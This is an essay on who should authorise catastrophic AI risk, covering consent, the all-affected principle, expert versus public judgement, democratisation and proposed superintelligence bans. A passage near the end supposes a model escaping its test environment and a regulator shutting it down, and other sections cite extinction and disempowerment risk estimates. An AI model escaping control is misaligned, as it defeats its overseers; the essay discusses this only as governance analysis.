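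If the symmetry is complete, however, so that every available choice exposes people to a deadly risk they have not accepted, the presumption against building disappears. But this gives developers no special right to choose for everyone else, and if people will die whatever is decided, those whose lives are at stake have good reason to want to make the decision together. The reply therefore weakens the claim that developers must stop until the public agrees more than it weakens the claim that the public should decide.

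That leaves a practical dispute about what should happen while the public decides. People who want permission first have to accept that some patients will die during the discussion, and those who want to continue have to accept that a catastrophe could happen before it ends. A society can end a pause but can't reverse an extinction, which favours waiting, although the deaths of patients during a pause are also irreversible.

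Bostrom also makes an argument that does not depend on today's patients. He defines an existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure to develop advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp answer that few people share this definition. They also cite an estimate that natural hazards carry at most a 0.05% chance of human extinction per century, and see no reason why guarding against asteroids would require developing every dangerous technology. This is a good answer to the fear that stopping would doom humanity, but it does not address what stopping would mean for cancer patients today. Bostrom's argument also does not apply to a delay of a few years, since that is not a permanent failure.

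### Who belongs to the public

A body that acts for everyone needs a way to decide who "everyone" includes. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, give the most popular answer, that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether "affected" means actually, probably or only possibly affected.

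The choice matters because the first option is circular. Suppose a country votes on a dam that would take water from farmers across the border. The dam affects the farmers only if it goes ahead, so whether they should have had a vote depends on the result, which may itself depend on whether they had one. Robert Goodin therefore argues in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that a consistent principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. In practice, that gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

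*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but objects that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. Although giving the whole world a vote would be absurd for a town library, it is what one would expect for a risk of human extinction, because that danger threatens everyone.

A rival principle gives a vote to everyone who has to obey a law. An American law on frontier AI would bind developers in California but not a farmer in Kenya, so the farmer would have no vote on it, even though both could die in an AI catastrophe. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious problems with this principle and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, since having to obey a law is one way of being affected by it.

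Congress could authorise frontier AI on behalf of Americans, but they make up about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% would have had no say. The authorisation would be incomplete but would still have some value. A national regulator that licenses a virus laboratory also acts without the votes of foreigners, and its permission still counts for more than the laboratory's own. An agreement among many countries would come closer to the consent of everyone at risk, though it would take longer to reach.

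Equal votes need a separate defence. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if people have a say because of their interests, it isn't obvious that those with more to lose should have only one vote. The stakes in extinction are nearly equal, since everyone could lose their life. They are much less equal in everyday decisions such as loans and university admissions, where *Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) also calls for people to have a say.

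Future people can't vote, and extinction would prevent them from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. An advocate appointed to speak for them would have to guess what they want. One who shared Bostrom's views in *Astronomical Waste* would accept millions of years of delay to make their existence slightly more likely, while another might stress that they would inherit the cures. Appointing an advocate would bring this disagreement into the decision-making body without resolving it.

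### "No one voted for this"

In November 2026, Dario Amodei denied an Axios report suggesting that he wanted humanity to surrender its free will to AI. He wrote that his essays had constantly stressed "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) replied that any such process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all. "No one voted for this," Lovely wrote, "nor would they if given the chance." He accused Amodei of a "nonconsensual choice to gamble with all of our lives".

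Lovely's best evidence is about timing. In September, Amodei told CBS that he could imagine several democratic governments overseeing AI jointly, but that this would be "the work of years". He feared that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a company could. Yet he has also written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. Companies could therefore build such AI before joint oversight exists, and permission given afterwards would not be permission to build it.

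Nobody voted for the telephone or the World Wide Web, and a free society lets people invent things without asking permission, so the lack of a vote on AI is not an objection by itself. Lovely needs the first two premises to explain why AI is different, and Amodei supports much of the first by saying publicly how dangerous AI could be. Lovely compares him to an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to letting governments have a say in its use.

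Lovely also objects that AGI would replace human workers, and the consent argument is much weaker there. A shop that loses its customers to a better one suffers a harm it never agreed to, but it had no right to keep them. Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal (2024), in *AGI and Democracy*, offer a better basis for this objection. They argue that people in a democracy should govern together as equals, so a few companies should not decide alone to transform everyone's society. On this view, even perfectly safe AGI would need a democratic "greenlight". They add that companies which invite public input still control the agenda. Lovely makes the same criticism of an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped revise the principles for Anthropic's Claude.

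Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. It is a fair example of the right to refuse, but a weak guide to how easy it would be to refuse AI, because no country feared losing a war or a trillion-dollar industry by banning human cloning.

Lovely predicts that people would vote no, but the consent argument doesn't depend on that. A well-informed public might decide that the possible cures were worth the danger. Anyone who objects to AI only because nobody asked the public would have to accept that decision, unless the risk was shared so unfairly that no majority had the right to approve it.

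## Whether experts or the public decide better

Even if the public has a right to decide which AI risks to take, it may decide badly. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp believe that diverse groups make better judgements, which would give public control a practical advantage as well as a moral one. Defenders of expert rule reply that most people know too little about AI to judge it. Both sides can be partly right, because a decision about risk involves several judgements that require different kinds of knowledge.

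### Questions of fact and questions of value

Deciding whether to accept a risk from AI involves both a question of fact, which is how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and a question of value, which is how much danger is worth accepting for a cure. Nobody knows the answer to the question of fact. A virologist knows more than a bus driver about how hard it is to make a pathogen, but not about how much risk the bus driver should accept for a new treatment.

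A risk threshold depends on both facts and values. Suppose a government blocks any model whose expected harm (harm times probability, as in McCarthy's rule) exceeds its benefit. If a model would save 100,000 lives and a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the threshold is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Someone who thinks losing 100 million people at once is ten times worse than losing them one by one would set it at 0.01%. If testers estimate the risk at 0.05%, a person using the first threshold would release the model and a person using the second would block it, even though both accept the estimate.

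Values also affect the testing. Suppose testers run a model 300 times in situations where it could do harm, and it never does any. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would pass all 300 runs about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Testers who will tolerate a 5% chance of passing such a model can therefore conclude that the rate is below 1%. Those who will tolerate only a 1% chance need about 460 clean runs. Which standard they should use depends on how bad it would be to release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and they can't work that out from statistics alone. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. An expert who simply announces that a model is safe has made that choice for everyone.

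In a piece for Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann urges the public to resist companies that present such decisions as purely technical. She wants people to ask, among other questions, "Who decides what counts as progress?"

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose *n* people (an odd number) vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is

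$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are right, and the sum covers every case in which those people form a majority. As the group grows, *P* rises towards one if *p* is above one half and falls towards zero if *p* is below it.

| Group | Accuracy of each member | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 voters | 60% | 98% |
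| 101 voters | 55% | 84% |
| 101 voters | 45% | 16% |
| 5 experts | 80% | 94% |

A crowd of mediocre judges can beat a few good ones, but only if the crowd is accurate enough. The voters do better than the five experts at 60% accuracy and worse at 55%. Nobody has measured the public's accuracy on questions about catastrophic AI risk to within five percentage points, so we can't use the theorem to decide which group to trust with them.

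Independence is a bigger problem. People who read the same misleading report tend to make the same mistake, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other. Suppose the shared evidence is misleading 20% of the time, and each voter then has only a 30% chance of being right, compared with 67.5% the rest of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority of 101 voters is now right about 80% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if their votes were independent. The majority is already almost always right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so adding a million voters would make almost no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) says that a very large group is only as good as the facts available to it.

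People are likely to make the same errors about AI, because much of the evidence about the most capable models comes from the few companies that build them. Experts are no exception. They read the same papers and often work for the same employers, so agreement among 50 of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but philosophers disagree about whether there is one to how much risk people should accept. If there isn't, the theorem gives no reason to put that question to a vote, and the case for a vote would have to rest on fairness to the people who bear the risk.

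### Hong and Page on diversity

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page offered a different argument, summed up as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) illustrates the idea with four solutions to a problem, ranked from worst to best. Anna (the names are added here) can turn the worst into the second-worst and the second-best into the best, but she gets stuck on the second-worst. Ben can only turn the second-worst into the second-best. Anna is the better problem solver on average, but two people with her skills would get stuck where she does, while Anna and Ben together always reach the best solution.

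Hong and Page tested the idea in a computer simulation. Simple programs searched for the highest value among 2,000 points on a circle, and each program moved by its own sequence of three step lengths between 1 and 20. Of the 6,840 possible programs, ten chosen at random did better as a team than the ten that performed best alone.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), Abigail Thompson reproduced this result but argued that it shows much less than Hong and Page believed. In her run, three of the ten best programs used the same step lengths (6, 10 and 17) in different orders, which would explain why they got stuck in similar places. But when she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the simulation demonstrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew. The philosopher Daniel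 Singer has since defended the original interpretation, arguing that a better measure of diversity explains the random teams' success.

Thompson's criticism of the theorem that accompanied the simulation is harder to answer. Hong and Page assume that the best problem solver sometimes fails and that all the problem solvers together never do. They compare a random group large enough to include a copy of every problem solver with a group made up only of copies of the best one. With six problem solvers, this could mean comparing 50 random picks with the best 50 out of 10,000 picks, which would almost certainly be 50 copies of the same problem solver. The random group wins only because the assumptions guarantee it, and a government choosing advisers doesn't have copies of the same person to choose from.

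Two other assumptions of the theorem matter more for decisions about AI. Everyone in the model ranks the possible solutions in the same order, and nobody ever makes a solution worse. People arguing about the pace of AI disagree about which outcomes are better, so a change that one person considers an improvement may seem like a mistake to another. The theorem therefore does not apply to the value questions that divide them.

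Hélène Landemore, who wants a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI, used both results to argue for democracy in her 2013 book *Democratic Reason*. She argues that people who think differently find better options when they discuss a problem together, as Hong and Page suggest. Majority voting then picks the best one, as Condorcet suggests. Since larger groups usually contain more ways of thinking, she favors including many people, or a random sample if not everyone can take part. Romaniega objects that Hong and Page's theorem doesn't support this step from diversity to numbers, and that ability matters more than diversity under more realistic assumptions.

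A more modest version of Landemore's argument still holds. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* finds that random groups tend to use more varied methods than expert groups when a problem has many misleading partial solutions and many possible ways to search. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and individual ability mattered more for hard technical problems. A panel that estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe should therefore include people from several fields, while the best engineers available should repair a faulty safeguard.

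### The case for experts

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the Georgetown political philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by people with relevant knowledge. He compares the electorate to a jury. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to have an ignorant majority impose high-stakes decisions on them. His suggestions include extra votes for people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, and a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws but not make them.

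If the comparison is sound, it applies especially to AI, where a mistake could kill people who voted the other way. But somebody has to decide who is competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others. He rejects epistocracy because nobody can identify those people beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone who lost their say could reasonably object. Identifying them would be hard in AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, and any sensible test of competence would admit both. Yet their estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

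The economist Anthony Downs's 1957 theory of rational ignorance explains why voters might know so little. Learning about an issue takes time, and one vote almost never changes the result. If every level of support for a proposal is equally likely, the chance that one vote decides the result is one divided by the number of voters. If the right decision would gain a voter $50,000, a well-informed vote is worth at most a twentieth of a cent to that voter in an electorate of 100 million. In an assembly of 101 people, it could be worth about $500, which would justify several days of reading.

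Downs's argument is a good reason not to settle technical questions by referendum, but it doesn't favour experts over a small group of ordinary citizens, who would have the same reason to study the questions. It also depends on voters caring mainly about themselves. A voter who cares as much about a $50,000 gain for each of 100 million people as about their own gain should value an informed vote at $50,000.

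In *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, Lahlou (2025) argues that the volume and complexity of information about AI overwhelms governments as well as individuals. He cites research finding that rules requiring a human to oversee an algorithm fail when the overseer lacks the time and attention to check it. Giving a decision to a regulator improves it only if the regulator has the staff to understand the subject.

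Johannes Himmelreich's objection to public participation is narrower than Brennan's. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he supports democratic control but opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He thinks participation duplicates existing institutions, creates moral blind spots, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustices of its own. He would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

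He also doubts that AI needs this kind of public approval. According to *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024), he thinks participation is worth the resources it takes where there is coercive power, pervasive impact or a shared system of cooperation, and that AI adds none of these to what already exists. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, for example, the bank could already refuse them. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, courts and banks depend on it.

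Himmelreich's doubt is more convincing for the bank than for a frontier model. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could kill people who had never used it, which is about as pervasive as an impact can be. His worry about expense and duplication still applies, because citizens can't examine every model and legislatures already exist to act for them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends indirect democratic oversight. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) concede that democratisation may have drawbacks, but they consider eight common sceptical arguments to be misconceptions.

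### Kitcher and the expert's conflict of interest

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science should pursue the questions that a hypothetical group of citizens, representing the different views in society, would choose. Experts would first teach them what each line of research could achieve. The citizens would then listen to one another's needs and try to agree on priorities, while scientists would decide how to investigate the chosen questions. Kitcher calls this "well-ordered science". He rejects both the idea that scientists should simply follow their own curiosity and what he calls vulgar democracy, in which people vote on research projects they know little about.

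Kitcher's account doesn't require his ideal group to meet. If it never does, somebody has to guess what it would choose, and the people best placed to guess are often the scientists whose projects would be affected. A real assembly could test the guess, though it would never be as well informed or considerate as the one he imagines.

In 1975 scientists set the agenda themselves when they met at Asilomar in California, with almost no public participation, to agree on safety rules for moving genes between organisms. In The Conversation in 2023, a research group from the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested that a broader meeting would probably have discussed cost and access too, and might have helped to prevent today's gene therapies for sickle cell disease from being unaffordable. That may be too much to expect of a meeting held almost 50 years earlier, but patients would plausibly have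 raised questions that the biologists didn't.

AI experts have a more direct conflict of interest. Many work for companies that profit from a decision to go ahead. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, complains in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise and so write the terms of their own regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of AI experts, six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

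The split doesn't prove that money distorts anyone's judgement. People inside a company may know of precautions that outsiders can't see, and people who distrust AI companies are less likely to join one. A financial interest can also lead people to favour stricter rules, which was JD Vance's complaint about companies that already dominate the market. Excluding everyone with a financial interest would rule out most of the people who have worked on frontier models. It is more practical to let them give evidence but not decide how much risk is acceptable.

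### How far experts disagree about catastrophe

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, which complicates leaving the decision to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, ranging from less than 0.01% (LeCun) through 10–20% (Hinton) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Part of the gap arises because some of these people mean extinction and others include a permanent loss of human control, but differing definitions can't explain all of it.

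Surveys give a less selective picture. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave such outcomes a probability of at least 10%. A minority of very high answers raises the mean, so a government that wanted to stop AI if the risk exceeded 10% would continue if it used the median and stop if it used the mean.

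Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* say that attention to such speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination. Grace, who led the survey, responds to objections about its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) and says that people have underestimated how robust those methods are. The answers clearly depend a great deal on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that when the audience of a public event at Harvard was asked a similar question before the event began, the mean answer was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and any consultation open to everyone would have the same problem of self-selection.

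In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to see whether discussion could narrow such differences. The participants were 80 experts on various global dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for accuracy and for persuading others, but this hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups on AI. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

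The superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year or two, so it gives less reason to trust them on long-term dangers. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more. For example, the superforecasters thought it very unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts' better guesses about capability don't show that they are right about extinction. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term dangers, but it must wait for questions that resolve in 2030. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about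 the chance of AI directly killing more than a tenth of humanity.

### Experts and the public compared

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pew survey in which university and company experts differed. Pew questioned 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It found the experts among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, and their figures represent only the people who replied.

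| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | about 60% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

Ignorance might explain some of the public's pessimism, but probably not all of it. An AI researcher who expects to gain from AI and a cashier who expects to lose can both be right, and about three-quarters of both experts and the public expect AI to reduce the number of cashiers. The public is also less pessimistic than experts on some questions. For example, only 33% of adults expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62% of experts.

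Experts' views also differ by gender. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. On those figures, about 50% of a panel with equal numbers of men and women would be optimistic, instead of 56%. Whoever chooses the experts can therefore influence the answer, even if everyone they appoint is qualified.

The two groups agreed most on regulation, with majorities of both fearing that the government would do too little. Other polls suggest that the public's answers depend on how the question is worded. But the experts' answers in this survey don't support the idea that only an uninformed public wants stricter rules.

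### Dividing the decision

Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may release a new model. Experts should estimate the danger and the benefit, and rational ignorance is a good reason not to put those estimates to a mass vote. The jury theorem and the modest version of Hong and Page's result support using a panel whose members come from different fields and employers, and who write down their estimates before hearing one another's. Company staff can give the panel evidence, but their conflict of interest counts against letting them control its conclusions.

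The public, or representatives it can remove, should set the threshold for acceptable risk and decide how sure testers must be that a model is below it. Brennan's argument has least force here, because a test of political knowledge can't identify whose view of acceptable risk is correct. On Kitcher's argument, people should hear from experts before they choose. Once there is a threshold, Himmelreich's concern about the burden of participation favours letting an accountable agency apply it to each model, since asking the public every time would exhaust people.

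The hardest decision to assign to either experts or the public is what to do when the experts disagree. With a threshold of 1%, the median expert's estimate in the 2022 tournament would have stopped AI development, while the median superforecaster's would have let it continue. A government could use the median of all the estimates, act on the highest credible one, or require the developer to convince most of the panel. Each rule protects against a different mistake, so choosing between them is partly a value judgment. If the public leaves that choice to the panel, or to the official who appoints it, the threshold the public voted for may have little effect on the outcome.

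## What counts as a democratic decision

If voters choose a threshold for acceptable risk but officials can interpret it however they like, the voters control less than they seem to. AI companies that promise to "democratise" AI often offer even less control, because they mean only that more people will be able to use it.

In autumn 2026, Sam Altman said that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for people "having the agency". He was explaining why OpenAI is less strict about safeguards than Anthropic, so the agency he had in mind was mostly the freedom to use AI as one likes. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. A customer can be free to use ChatGPT as she likes and still have no say in the dangers OpenAI exposes her to.

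### Access and control

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four things that people call democratisation:

- **Use.** More people can use AI, as when Microsoft promises to build it into every application.
- **Development.** More people can help to build it. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world created BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
- **Profits.** More people share the money. Under a proposed "windfall clause", a company would bind itself to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output.
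- **Governance.** More people influence the decisions about who may use, build and profit from AI.

Use, development and profits are forms of access, while governance is control. The two can conflict, because a public that controls AI may decide to restrict access to it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it, and someone could easily use it to find new poisons. Everyone can still have the medicines if only approved researchers use the tool.

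Wider access can increase risk in a way that wider control does not. Suppose each of *n* users has a small chance *q* of causing a disaster with a tool, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If *q* is one in a million, the chance is 0.1% with 1,000 users and 63% with a million. A million voters who decide which 1,000 people may use the tool do not increase *n*. Public control has its own dangers, because voters could decide recklessly and informing them properly might mean publishing details that help an attacker. But the danger doesn't grow with each additional voter the way it does with each additional user.

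A restriction on access also has to work. Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and a week later someone leaked it onto the internet. Google withheld the code for a technique that copies visual styles, and one person reproduced it in 11 days. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download takes a decision away from the public, because a later vote to restrict the model would come too late.

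Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence, because wider access is good only if the people it affects want it. Their argument is persuasive for a tool that can design poisons, but less so for a harmless one such as a translation service, which a majority could vote to deny to a minority it disliked. Public control therefore needs limits, as in the example of the cure that a majority voted to withhold.

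### Progress, safety and participation

Siddarth, Huang and Wang, in *Launching the Collective Intelligence Project*, announced an organisation that would design new ways to govern powerful technologies. The founding paper of the Collective Intelligence Project describes a trilemma between progress (more technological capability), safety, and participation (public input and self-determination). It says that each of three camps gives up one of them:

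- **Capitalist acceleration** gives up safety for progress. People take part as customers and investors.
- **Authoritarian technocracy** gives up participation for safety. Only a few companies or governments may develop dangerous technology, and they may watch everyone else closely to enforce this.
- **Shared stagnation** gives up progress for participation. People share power more widely and hold technology back.

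The meaning of "participation" shifts during the argument between access, which customers and investors have, and control, which people living under a technocracy lack most. Once the two are separated, much of the conflict between participation and safety turns out to be between access and safety.

The supposed conflict between participation and progress also weakens. A public in control might choose fast development because it wanted the cures. If it chose caution, progress would slow, but people would get what they asked for. Participation itself slows progress only when the decision takes a long time to make.

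The Project thinks the trilemma can be escaped, and says the camps only assume they must make these sacrifices. It wants institutions that serve all three goals and settle any remaining trade-offs using evidence and people's preferences. People would still have to choose a balance between progress and safety, and participation is a way to make that choice.

### Whether safety concentrates power

In September 2026 the journalist Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason that the AI safety movement makes AI less transparent and more concentrated. He accused would-be regulators, including heads of AI companies, of trying to keep the technology under "an unaccountable monopoly". He said a ban on uncontrolled research would prevent the public from understanding AI and building defences against its harmful uses.

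Petti is right about access. If developers are not allowed to publish their most powerful models, fewer outsiders can study them, find their faults or build rival products. Intermediate options include letting people query a model on the company's computers or giving approved researchers deeper access, but someone has to decide which researchers to approve.

But whether a monopoly is accountable depends on who controls it. A company that locks up its best model and answers to nobody fits Petti's description. A government that lets only licensed laboratories handle a deadly virus restricts access just as tightly, but voters can replace that government. Some safety rules, such as California's SB 53, also make AI more transparent without stopping anyone from publishing a model. Petti's argument is strongest against safety measures that let companies decide who gets access. It supports putting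 those decisions under public control at least as much as it supports publishing every model.

### Six levels of public power

*Democratic AI is Possible* provides a scale for how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company or government that can decide alone, has handed over to a democratic process. The scale is based on the levels used for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving has passed from the person to the machine. The democratic process begins with a question, called the remit, and a population. A representative group from that population, usually chosen by lot, then makes a decision.

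Each level above zero adds one power. The paper illustrates them with rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

| Level | Power added | Rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes the rules alone. |
| 1 | Informing | Citizens make recommendations, and the company uses them as it sees fit. |
| 2 | Specifying | Citizens write finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance. |
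| 3 | Binding | The citizens' rules take effect, and the company can't veto them unless they prove unworkable. |
| 4 | Initiating | A binding process starts automatically when the company is about to deploy a new model. |
| 5 | Governing the process | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how to reopen the rules. |

Anthropic has worked at the bottom two levels. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. That process belongs at level 0, and the 2023 exercise with about 1,000 Americans belongs at level 1. Anthropic trained a research model on the participants' principles but used only one of them to train a model it released.

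A process's level means little unless we know which questions it covers. An assembly could have binding power over a chatbot's tone while the company alone decides whether to train a more dangerous model. Up to level 3, the company chooses when to ask the public and what to ask. At level 4 it has to ask, but only about a subject fixed beforehand. Even at level 5, the public's power is limited to that subject. A company can also be at different levels for different decisions, so one that advertises a level 4 process might still decide at level 0 whether to build its next model.

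A higher level is also not always better. The framework measures quality separately, by criteria such as whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether anyone could manipulate them, and whether outsiders can follow how they reached their decision. If the participants are badly informed, asking for their advice is safer than being bound by their verdict.

For catastrophic risk, a company's promise to obey an assembly has two further weaknesses. The company's owners could break the promise unless a contract or law enforced it, and it would not bind the company's rivals.

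### Four institutions compared

Each of the main democratic institutions has a different weakness. A law, for example, can bind every developer in a country at once, but it is slow to pass and few voters will ever read it.

| Institution | Who sets the question | Who is bound | Usual speed | How others can capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Legislators, especially those who control the timetable | Everyone under the country's law | Months or years | Lobbying and campaign money |
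| Referendum | The government, the legislature or petitioners, depending on the country | Everyone under the country's law, if the result is binding | Months | Slanted wording and misleading campaigns |
| Citizens' assembly | Whoever convenes it | Nobody, unless the convenor has agreed to comply | Months | Choice of question, experts and reading material |
| Accountable agency | The legislature that gave it its powers | The companies it regulates | Days to months | Reliance on industry for staff and information, and pressure from politicians |

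Seger and colleagues note that using existing institutions avoids the need to invent new ones, but these institutions can get stuck in old political quarrels and have no power outside democratic countries. A referendum gives every citizen an equal vote, which suits a broad question such as whether to ban superintelligence, but not how many test runs a model should pass, which few voters would have reason to study. The United States also has no procedure for a national referendum.

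An assembly chosen by lot has an advantage over an open consultation because people with strong opinions can't simply volunteer. Members also have no donors to please. But voters can't remove them, and a small group may misrepresent the country by chance. By Condorcet's arithmetic, if 55% of a country favours a policy, a random group of 101 people will contain a majority for it only 84% of the time, before discussion changes anyone's mind. With 1,001 people, the figure is about 99.9%. Organisers can reduce the error by matching the group to the population on characteristics such as age and region.

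Only an agency could respond in time if a model escaped from a test environment. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set the limits of emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. For example, an assembly might let a regulator shut down any escaped model for 30 days. The regulator could then act within hours on a decision that citizens had spent months discussing, though only in emergencies that someone had foreseen.

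### A ban that waits for public agreement

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, launched a short Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" (plex, *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

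Both conditions have to hold, so either scientists or the public can keep the ban in place. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description covers only the scientific condition. Under the Statement, the public could also refuse a system that every scientist considered safe.

The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in" or name anyone to declare that the public has agreed. The phrase could mean 51% or 80% support, in one country or in all of them. Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that opinion polls give only broad indications of how people judge a proposal, so polls couldn't settle whether the public has agreed. Buy-in is also weaker than authorisation, because a company can produce it with advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed, remembers hearing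 "We need to sell the public on AGI" at OpenAI.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a real ban would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. His exchange with the signatories appears in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

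Ball is right that the Statement leaves out the hardest part, who would enforce the ban and who would control the enforcer. But a ban doesn't have to create a world government. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international body inspects factories, while the member states keep their own governments and can outvote one another on how the body works. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to check, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its computers are training. Still, countries can negotiate how much power inspectors need and who can overrule them.

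### A ban by act of Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in September 2026 that does specify an enforcer. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

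The bill combines legislation with an agency. Elected politicians would decide that superintelligence is unacceptable, and officials would judge each system with advice from a board of experts. Voters could remove the politicians, and a later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban. As its sponsors summarise it, the bill does not separately require public agreement, as the Statement does, and it gives no role to a citizens' assembly.

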